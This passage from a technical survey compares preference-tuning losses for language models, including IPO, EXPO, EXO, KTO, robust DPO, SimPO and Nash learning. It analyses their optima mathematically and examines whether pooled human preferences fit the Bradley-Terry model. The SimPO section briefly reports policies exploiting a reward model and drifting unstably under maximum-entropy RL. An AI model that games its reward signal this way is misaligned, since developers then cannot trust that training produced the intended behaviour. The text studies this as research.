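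In the ordinary case, where annotators compare every pair and are never unanimous, DPO's population loss, like IPO's, is convex in the logits and has a single optimum, so the uniqueness theorem described earlier does not distinguish IPO from DPO. IPO's advantage is that its optimum stays finite when annotators are unanimous. IPO also needs no assumption about the form of preferences, which is why the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls it "preference model free".

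In exchange, the IPO optimum depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes it as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. For example, three responses might follow the Bradley-Terry model, with A beating B 60% of the time, A beating C 90% and B beating C 86%. If all three are equally common in the data, IPO raises the log-ratio of A to B by $0.081/\beta$. If 80% of the sampled responses are C, the increase is $0.054/\beta$. The DPO optimum raises the log-ratio by $0.41/\beta$ in both cases.

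Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also write that IPO "always regularizes its solution" toward the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio of two probabilities. If both fall to a tenth of their reference values, $h$ does not change. IPO can also leave a pair in the wrong order, because the bounded target that prevents overfitting also limits how much training can correct. Chen and colleagues proved that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected response whenever the reference log-ratio is below $-1/(2\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that threshold is −5, and Yang and colleagues measured many reference log-ratios far below it. On hard labels, DPO would eventually reverse such pairs because its target has no limit.

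The experiments supporting IPO used three or four responses and no language model. In the first, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO put all its probability on A at every value of beta, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when beta was large. With beta at 1, the exact IPO optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. In the second experiment, one response never won. DPO drove its probability to zero at every value of beta, while IPO lowered it gradually. However, the dataset printed in the paper omits the third response, and neither loss changes the logit of a response that never appears, so those data can hardly have produced the reported curves.

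In a third test, with four responses and partly circular preferences, IPO chose $y_4$, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose $y_1$, which beats $y_2$ 99% of the time but loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues blame the 99% figure for skewing DPO's choice. The population losses do not support this. Setting the derivative of DPO's loss to zero gives, for each response $i$ with implicit reward $r_i$,

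$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j \mu_j\,P(y_i\succ y_j)$$

The left side rises with $r_i$, and the right side is the average win rate. DPO therefore ranks responses by win rate, as IPO does, and with a uniform reference policy both should choose $y_4$. The difference must come from how the experiment sampled its pairs or how long it trained.

### A stricter test of what beta should do

IPO keeps the reference policy relevant when annotators agree. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, and Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, asked for more. Their ideal policy gives responses in proportion to their Bradley-Terry strength, so that

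$$P(y_1\succ y_2|x) = \frac{\pi^\circ(y_1|x)}{\pi^\circ(y_1|x)+\pi^\circ(y_2|x)}$$

If people prefer one answer to another two to one, the policy $\pi^\circ$ produces the preferred answer twice as often as the other. A loss meets the strong interpolation criterion if its optimum approaches $\pi^\circ$ as beta falls to its lower limit, approaches the reference policy as beta rises to its upper limit, and lies between the two policies for intermediate values of beta. Under the weak criterion, as beta falls to its lower limit, the optimum instead approaches a policy that always gives the single best response.

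Hu and colleagues proved that DPO meets the weak criterion if no preference is unanimous, and that IPO meets it even without that condition. They also proved that neither meets the strong one, and nor can any other loss of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\psi\left(m\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right) - m\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),\,\beta\right)\right]$$

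where $m$ is any increasing function and $\psi$ has a single valley. DPO, IPO and several generalisations of DPO all belong to this family.

A companion theorem covers reference policies that are already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under mild conditions on the data, any loss in the family that improves the policy on prompts where it is poor must make it worse on prompts where it is ideal. DPO does this because it adds the preferences to a reference policy that already reflects them. If the reference policy is already $\pi^\circ$, which is proportional to $e^{r}$, the DPO optimum is proportional to $e^{r}\cdot e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an ideal policy of 60%, 30% and 10% over three responses becomes 78%, 20% and 2%.

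The same calculation applies to RLHF, which has the same optimum, so the theorems count against penalising KL divergence from a reference policy in general, not only against DPO. How much they matter depends on whether $\pi^\circ$ is the right ideal. If 90% of annotators prefer an answer that names the correct president of South Africa to one that names the wrong president, $\pi^\circ$ gives the wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where it gives either of the two. Such variation might be welcome when the request is for a poem. Hu and colleagues accept that the value of the strong criterion may depend on the application.

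They propose two losses, both called EXPO, that meet the criteria. The first is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}\right)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The first version of the loss has two terms. One is an expectation equal to DPO's loss with beta set to 1 and no reference policy, and its population minimum is $\pi^\circ$. The other amounts to supervised training on the reference policy's own samples. If the reference policy is already ideal, both terms have the same minimum, so minimizing the loss leaves that policy unchanged. The second version fits the policy's implied preference probability to a weighted average of the label and the reference policy's implied probability.

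The first version also handles a unanimous label better than DPO does. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and beta at 1, its optimum gives the winner a probability of 75%, while DPO's gives it 100%. However, the proofs treat each prompt separately. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so improving the policy on prompts where it does poorly can still disturb it on prompts where it does well.

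In small simulations where $\pi^\circ$ gave three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and beta was close to zero, EXPO recovered those probabilities, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on one response. The results with Llama-3-Base-8B were less clear-cut.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
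| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| EXPO, second version | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO beat DPO only after the correction for length, and IPO did worse than DPO on both measures, despite keeping its interpolation property under broader conditions. The diversity results are more relevant, because $\pi^\circ$ differs from DPO's limit mainly in spreading its probability. On a dialogue dataset, 33% to 35% of EXPO's two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 29% for DPO. That agrees with the theorem but is not evidence that users would prefer the answers.

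### EXO and the direction of the divergence

Hu and colleagues also proved that restricting the policies, for example through weight decay, can give DPO and RLHF different optima. In a simulation with three responses, the optima moved further apart as the weight decay increased. Hu and colleagues traced the difference to the two directions in which one can measure KL divergence. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) also started from this distinction in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*.

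Maximising the RLHF objective, as shown earlier, is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This "reverse" divergence is large when the policy produces responses that $\pi^*$ would rarely give. Ji and colleagues proved that DPO, extended to many responses scored by a reward model, instead minimises the "forward" divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large when the policy misses responses that $\pi^*$ would give. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, both divergences are lowest at $\pi^*$. Otherwise, minimising the forward divergence tends to spread probability over everything $\pi^*$ covers and the poor responses in between, while minimising the reverse divergence tends to concentrate it on one group of good responses.

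Efficient exact optimization (EXO) draws $K$ responses from the fine-tuned model and minimises the reverse divergence between two distributions over them, one from the policy's log ratios and one from the reward model. As $K$ goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss points in exactly the direction that improves the RLHF objective, for any parameters and any network. This result distinguishes EXO from DPO, and is unusual because it holds outside the tabular class.

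The word "exact" fits the reward-model version with unlimited samples. For ordinary preference pairs, Ji and colleagues set $K$ to 2 and replace the label with a softened one, giving the chosen response a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. Writing $q=\sigma(\beta h)$, the loss for a pair becomes

$$q\log\frac{q}{1-\varepsilon} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}$$

Averaging over annotators who prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

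$$\beta h = (2p-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The RLHF optimum has $\beta h = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, EXO's target is 2.1 at a 73% preference, where RLHF's is 1.0, and 4.6 at a 99.9% preference, where RLHF's is 6.9. No single $\varepsilon$ makes the two formulas agree. EXO's practical loss therefore has a different optimum from RLHF even with unlimited data, while DPO's population loss has the same optimum as RLHF. EXO's target rises linearly with $p$ and has an upper limit, so it resembles IPO.

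In the experiments, EXO did much better than DPO. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries to the ones people had chosen at these rates:

| Training signal | DPO | EXO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 30.5% | 55.0% | n/a |
| Reward model | 41.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% |

The comparison in the first row changes two things at once, since standard DPO has no softened labels. The second row is a better test of the theory because both losses fit the same reward model. Even there, Ji and colleagues used the same settings for both methods in the main comparison instead of tuning each one. The theorem doesn't explain EXO's lead over PPO, since it makes EXO's direction the same as reinforcement learning's. Ji and colleagues attribute that lead to more stable optimisation.

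### KTO and prospect theory

IPO, EXPO and EXO all keep DPO's data format. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than gains. With $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the value of a response is

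$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and training raises the average value. The reference point $z_0$ is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which KTO treats as a constant when it computes gradients.

The connection to psychology is loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's power function with a logistic curve because the power function made training unstable. The default weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1, which removes loss aversion. They found that weighting gains slightly more than losses usually worked best.

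The KTO paper defines a family of "human-aware losses", and its first theorem shows that DPO and a version of PPO belong to it. KTO belongs too, so membership cannot explain an advantage over DPO. In the paper's experiments, members of the family matched or beat two non-members, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters.

A later proposition does separate KTO from DPO. As a response's implicit reward goes to plus or minus infinity, its effect on KTO's gradient shrinks to zero. Suppose $\beta(r-z_0)$ is −5 for a response labelled desirable, so its implicit reward is far below the reference point despite the label. The slope of the logistic curve there is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the centre. DPO's weight on a pair with $\beta h$ at −5 is 0.993, nearly its maximum. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to labels that look like mistakes, but the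 same is true of correct labels that are hard to learn, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

Another theorem states that two rewards can produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy yet give people different values. It holds only because it assumes that the reference point $z_0$ stays fixed when a prompt-dependent constant is added to the reward. But in the paper's own definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average reward, so the constant would shift it by the same amount and cancel out.

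The last theorem concerns annotators who disagree, with a majority $p$ preferring $y_a$ to $y_b$. For DPO, it repeats the ranking condition from Chen and colleagues, under which the optimum can still favour $y_b$. KTO's update raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$ when the two weights are equal. The theorem thus compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's update, although DPO also moves in that direction when it starts from the reference policy.

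Comparing end points is less flattering to KTO. Each comparison becomes one desirable and one undesirable example, so the average value for this prompt is a constant plus

$$(2p-1)\Big[\sigma\big(\beta(r_a - z_0)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta(r_b - z_0)\big)\Big]$$

With $z_0$ held constant at each step, every update raises the probability of $y_a$ and lowers that of $y_b$, whatever beta is. If these are the only two responses, the policy keeps moving toward choosing $y_a$ 100% of the time, even when only 51% of preferences favour it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for behaving this way when preferences are unanimous.

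The empirical case for KTO is stronger than the theoretical one. After training on the UltraFeedback dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It scored 50.0% when KTO was trained on only one response from each pair. On MMLU, the model scored 58.6% with KTO and 58.2% with DPO. With Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the two methods' win rates did not differ significantly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried an offline version of PPO that has no equivalence theorem for preference data and uses only rewards of +1 and −1. It performed as well as DPO for every model except the largest, Llama-30B.

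### Label noise and calibration

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, has a guarantee that DPO lacks. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, less than half, are flipped at random. Write $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

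When this loss is averaged over the random flips, the reversed terms cancel and leave the clean DPO loss. Ordinary DPO does not correct for the flips. If 90% of people prefer one response to another and 20% of the labels are flipped, the preferred response wins 74% of the labeled comparisons, and DPO learns a reward gap of 1.0 instead of 2.2.

The accompanying bound, for policies whose logits are linear in known features, grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The same bound therefore requires about 2.8 times as much data with 20% noise, and 25 times as much with 40% noise. The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$, which cannot be estimated from the comparisons alone because a 74% preference could reflect either label noise or real disagreement. On a single hard label, the corrected loss falls without limit as $h$ grows,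 so the correction increases the pressure toward extreme policies that IPO was designed to remove.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Cal-DPO, from Xiao and colleagues in the same year, adds two squared penalties that pull $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ toward $1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen response and toward $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. The penalties are meant to give the implicit rewards a scale comparable to that of the true rewards. Unlike the DPO and IPO losses, the Cal-DPO loss increases if the probabilities of both responses collapse together.

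The targets are a convention, however, because comparisons contain no information about absolute reward. The targets also stay the same no matter how strongly people prefer the winner. With beta at 0.1, the chosen response's target is 148 times its reference probability, which is impossible if that probability is above 0.7%. Short answers often exceed this limit, while long responses fall well below it.

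### SimPO, which had no theorem

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) in 2024 without an optimality theorem. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. As Hu and colleagues describe it, SimPO is DPO with a constant in place of the reference policy, plus a margin $\gamma$ and a correction for length. The design has practical motives. A model generates text token by token, so average log-probability per token is closer to what guides generation than a ratio to another model is, and dropping the reference model saves memory.

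*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) supplied the theory a year later by deriving SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable instead of penalising its distance from a reference policy. The basic step is the same as in DPO's derivation. When a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy replaces the KL penalty, the reward equals $\alpha\log\pi$ plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels as it does in DPO.

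To get SimPO's length correction from the maximum-entropy objective, $\alpha$ has to become $\beta/|y|$. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero then leaves an extra $\beta/|y|$ in each reward, which cancels only between responses of equal length. The remaining difference is small for long responses, such as 0.01 between responses of 100 and 200 tokens when $\beta = 2$. The margin $\gamma$ is harder to account for, since the objective has no corresponding term.

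This reading gives SimPO the same kind of support that DPO has, an objective whose ideal optimum matches the loss under Bradley-Terry preferences. It did not predict the same paper's results from optimising the maximum-entropy objective with online reinforcement learning. Even at very low learning rates, policies exploited the reward model and drifted unstably from their starting point, while runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. SimPO itself trains on a fixed dataset for a limited time, and Hu and colleagues warn that without a reference policy one can never safely train it to convergence. Its good results therefore come from policies that stopped well short of the optimum the later theory describes.

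## Do human preferences have the form the proofs assume?

When people disagree, their pooled preferences generally do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if each person's own choices do. Theorists have worked out in some detail what DPO learns in that case. They know much less about how far developers' data departs from the model.

### The triangle condition

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the reward gap. Because reward gaps add up, the log-odds $f$ must cancel around any triangle of responses, from A to B to C and back to A:

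$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

Annotators can rank three responses consistently and still break this rule. If they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C with log-odds of 1 each, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to $1+1-1=1$ instead of 0.

A consistent order is therefore a weaker condition. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when such an order exists. Even this condition can fail with only three people. If they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

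The table shows the best-fitting rewards when annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Excess loss is the logistic loss minus the lowest value any predictor could reach.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum around the triangle | Best rewards for A, B, C | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 73% | 73% | 73% | 1 | 0.68, 0, −0.68 | 0.011 |
| 73% | 73% | 27% | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.111 |

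Wills and colleagues use the sum around the triangle to measure how badly preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Their measure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum when three responses are drawn independently from the source of the training data. They proved that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the model, provided no preference is unanimous.

Triangle-curl also bounds the lowest excess loss DPO can achieve with unrestricted rewards. This loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, and at least $\delta^2/6$ of it if all the annotators' and the model's probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the second row, triangle-curl is 0.22, because only two in nine random draws contain all three responses. With $\delta$ at 0.2, the bounds put the excess loss between 0.0015 and 0.0093. The actual value is 0.0074, slightly lower than in the table because the theorem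 also includes draws that pair a response with itself.

Another theorem bounds a trained network's excess loss by the sum of a structural term, a capacity term and a sampling term. More data reduces the sampling term and a bigger network reduces the capacity term, but neither changes the structural term, which is the triangle-curl divided by 24.

The bound is too loose to predict the loss of a real model. Its capacity term shrinks no faster than $(LN)^{-4/d}$, where $L$ and $N$ set the network's depth and width and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 as the size of LLaMA 7B's representation of a prompt and response, and with that many dimensions, doubling both depth and width would shrink the term by 0.14%. The sampling term is also large. With 60,000 comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, one part of it alone is 0.024 at 95% confidence, more than twice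 the structural term in the second row.

### What DPO is consistent for

DPO's loss targets the accuracy measure described earlier, which Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy. It counts a success whenever training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other one's, and half a success when the ratio of the two probabilities is unchanged. Because people disagree, even a perfect predictor usually scores below 100%. The maximum is 73% in the second and third rows of the table.

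Under the square-root bound given earlier, accuracy can fall about 14 percentage points below this maximum when the excess loss is 0.01. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. In the second row, the excess loss is 0.011, but no accuracy is lost because the fitted rewards rank the responses correctly. In the third row, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the policy stays at the reference and scores 50%. This is 23 points below the maximum, while the bound allows a shortfall of 47 points.

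The consistency result described earlier does not fully carry over to DPO, because DPO cannot treat every pair separately. If the preferences violate the triangle condition, DPO can miss the maximum even when the majority's order is consistent. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, DPO ranks responses by their average win rate, as noted earlier. B's average is 74% and A's is 51%, so DPO ranks B above A however much data it has, even though a majority prefers A to each alternative.

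Wills and colleagues warn that even the maximum score on this measure does not guarantee good answers. In the two-response example used earlier to check the equivalence theorem, the optimum reaches that maximum but gives the preferred response a probability of only 12%.

### Why pooled preferences break the model

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent the combined preferences of groups that each follow the model but have different rewards. Suppose half the annotators care only about accuracy and half only about politeness. Response A is accurate and polite, B is only polite, and C is neither. The first group's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 0 and 0, and the second group's are 3, 3 and 0. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the annotators together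 prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two rates would put the third at 88%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training instead finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. They tested this by altering a set of artificial preferences so that the Bradley-Terry model no longer fitted them, but the rewards of the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training recovered those rewards about as well as before, but the predicted preference probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences.

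They also found that the data always fit the Bradley-Terry model if chosen responses come from one source and rejected responses come independently from another. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer can arrange this by labelling a strong model's answers as chosen and a weak model's as rejected, but the fit is then not evidence of what people prefer. If the weak model is also the reference policy and beta is 1, DPO's population optimum is the strong model. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the independence fails when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

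A reward model with a more detailed representation of responses does not necessarily resolve the conflict between annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into one part from responses that the model cannot distinguish and another from preferences that no single reward can fit. If the model represented all responses identically, there would be no contradictions, but it would learn nothing. In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part fell and the second rose as the representation became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

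That last finding probably reflects how Dong and colleagues fitted the rewards. Their theorem assumes that a finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, so the fine model can express any reward the coarse one can. An exact fit therefore cannot get worse with more detail. Their lower bound also excludes some of the best fits, because it covers only rewards whose gap on each pair is no larger than that pair's log-odds. In the second row of the table, the best rewards for A and C differ by 1.37, while the log-odds are 1.

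### What has been measured

There is little direct evidence about language-model data. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no triangles to check, and Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating triangle-curl to future work. Shirali and colleagues used opinion polls from the Pew Research Center, in which respondents' political groups are known.

In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then ranked the options by average win rate, as DPO would. The third option came first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The last option had the highest average reward across users.

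The win-rate ranking also depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing those frequencies could alter the ranking for 306 (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These figures are based on rewards inferred from survey answers, and comparisons of chatbot responses might give quite different results.

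### The cost of fitting one reward to many people

Shirali and colleagues proved that, without information about the annotators, comparisons are not enough in general to rank responses by average reward, even though averaging people's rewards seems a natural way to serve a divided population. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other response, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from any other. A's average utility is 0.20, and every other response's is 0.08. But at a certain level of randomness in people's choices, the few users who strongly prefer A offset the many who mildly prefer the others, and every pair splits 50–50. No method can then tell from the comparisons which response is A.

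Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility this can cost. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $s$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case. When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

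$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

When $s$ is 5, this expression equals 2.5, the same ratio as in the example above. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most the square of the expression, which is 6.4 when $s$ is 5. With a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, their distortion can grow exponentially with $s$.

The exponential case arises when the data mostly compare responses that the policy will rarely produce. Let $s$ be 10. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from response C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, but one user in 5,000 gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. C almost always wins, but because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If C is about 25,000 times as common in the data as A or B, the fitted reward is higher for B than for A. If the reference policy also almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents the trained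 policy from producing C often. RLHF then trains the policy to produce B, with an average utility of 0.0002, instead of A, with 0.1.

Such lopsided data are unlikely, and distortion measures the worst case rather than what users typically experience. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is closer to usual practice.

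Knowing who made each judgment helps. Shirali and colleagues considered data in which one member of every user type judges each pair of responses. When all types agree, the log-odds that they chose one response over the other equal the sum of their reward gaps, so a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs recovers the optimal policy for the average reward. But Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If each of ten types preferred the same response 73% of the time, only about 4% of the data would remain.

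They tested the unanimous-pair loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To build the training set, they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the gain doesn't account for the data a developer would have to throw away when users disagreed.

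### Methods that do not assume Bradley-Terry

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. Two copies of the policy play a game in which each copy's score depends on how often people are predicted to prefer its responses to the other's, with the usual KL penalty. At the Nash equilibrium, neither copy can improve its score by changing only its own policy.

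Without the penalty, people prefer the equilibrium policy to any other policy at least half the time. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both B and C, the equilibrium always produces A, unlike DPO. In the cyclic example, it produces each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that the equilibrium also has the lowest possible distortion, 2.5 when $s$ is 5, for any reference policy and any KL limit. Their proof relies on the utility-maximising policy being one of the opponents that the equilibrium policy must match.

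With the penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $P(y\succ\pi^*)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses from $\pi^*$. The policy appears on both sides, so one has to search for it step by step. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, and online IPO do this in different ways. In the table, $\eta$ is a step size and $\tilde\pi_t$ is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference.

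| Method | Exact update | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$ | The latest policy converges to the equilibrium with the KL penalty |
| SPPO | $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$ | The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium without the penalty |
| Online IPO | A gradient step on the IPO loss, using pairs drawn from the current policy | If the updates stop, they stop at the equilibrium with the KL penalty |

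After $T$ rounds, Nash-MD's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most proportional to $1/T$, while SPPO's remaining disadvantage against the best opponent is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. SPPO's guarantee is for the average policy, but developers normally deploy the latest one, which can keep changing without converging when preferences are cyclic. Both theorems assume that each update sets every response's probability exactly, using the true win rates. In practice, engineers take gradient steps on a network and estimate win rates from a few samples, using preferences from a trained model.

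Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, introduced online IPO and proved that its expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which the policy improves against a copy of itself. This identifies where training could converge, but does not prove that it does. They also proposed IPO-MD, which draws its pairs from a mixture of the current policy and the reference, as Nash-MD does. Sampling whole responses from that mixture is infeasible, so they mixed the two models' predictions token by token, which gives a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

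They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, using labels from a 3-billion-parameter preference model. The language model PaLM 2 then compared pairs of summaries. It chose online IPO's summary over online DPO's 61% of the time, over that of Nash-MD-PG (a practical version of Nash-MD) 62% of the time, and over that of ordinary reinforcement learning 79% of the time. Online IPO and IPO-MD were about equal.

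The equilibrium theory does not explain these gaps. Calandriello and colleagues proved that IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG have the same resting point when their settings match, yet the judge preferred IPO-MD's summaries 61% of the time. Differences in optimisation or tuning are the more likely cause. The comparison with reinforcement learning was also uneven. They chose the reinforcement learning model from six settings after 10,000 training steps. For every other method, they picked the best of at least 75 saved models from runs of up to 30,000 steps, judging each by how often it beat the reinforcement learning model.

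## Can a real language model represent the optimum?

Even if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and developers have unlimited comparisons, DPO can end at the wrong policy if the language model cannot represent the right one. That policy can even have a lower expected reward than the reference policy.

### Where the derivation needs a table

As shown earlier, maximising the RLHF objective means minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The minimum is at $\pi^*$ only if the policy class contains $\pi^*$. DPO's derivation depends on the same condition, which a tabular policy class always meets.

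No language model is close to tabular. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, but a model with 8 billion parameters has fewer than $10^{10}$ numbers to adjust.

When $\pi^*$ is out of reach, the RLHF objective still has a best achievable policy, the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ averaged over prompts. It generally has no closed form. Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximation for large beta, when the policy stays near the reference. For a model with one adjustable parameter $t$ that starts at $t_0$, it reads

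$$t^* \approx t_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}, \qquad g(y) = \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)\Big|_{t=t_0}$$

where the covariance and variance are over responses from the reference policy. The function $g$ gives the rate at which a response's log-probability rises with $t$. If high-reward responses gain when $t$ goes up, the covariance is positive and $t$ should go up. For a model with many parameters, the variance becomes a matrix and the formula becomes a step of the natural policy gradient, an established method in reinforcement learning.

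### DPO as a projection

DPO settles on a different compromise. Write $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ for the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ for the number of times annotators compared $y$ with $y'$. Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues states that the implicit reward DPO learns is

$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}^\beta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P^*(y\succ y'|x)\,\Big\|\,P_r(y\succ y'|x)\Big)$$

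Here $P^*$ is the true preference probability, $P_r$ is the probability predicted from reward $r$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. The proof takes one step because, for each pair, DPO's population loss equals this divergence plus a term for annotator disagreement, which training cannot change.

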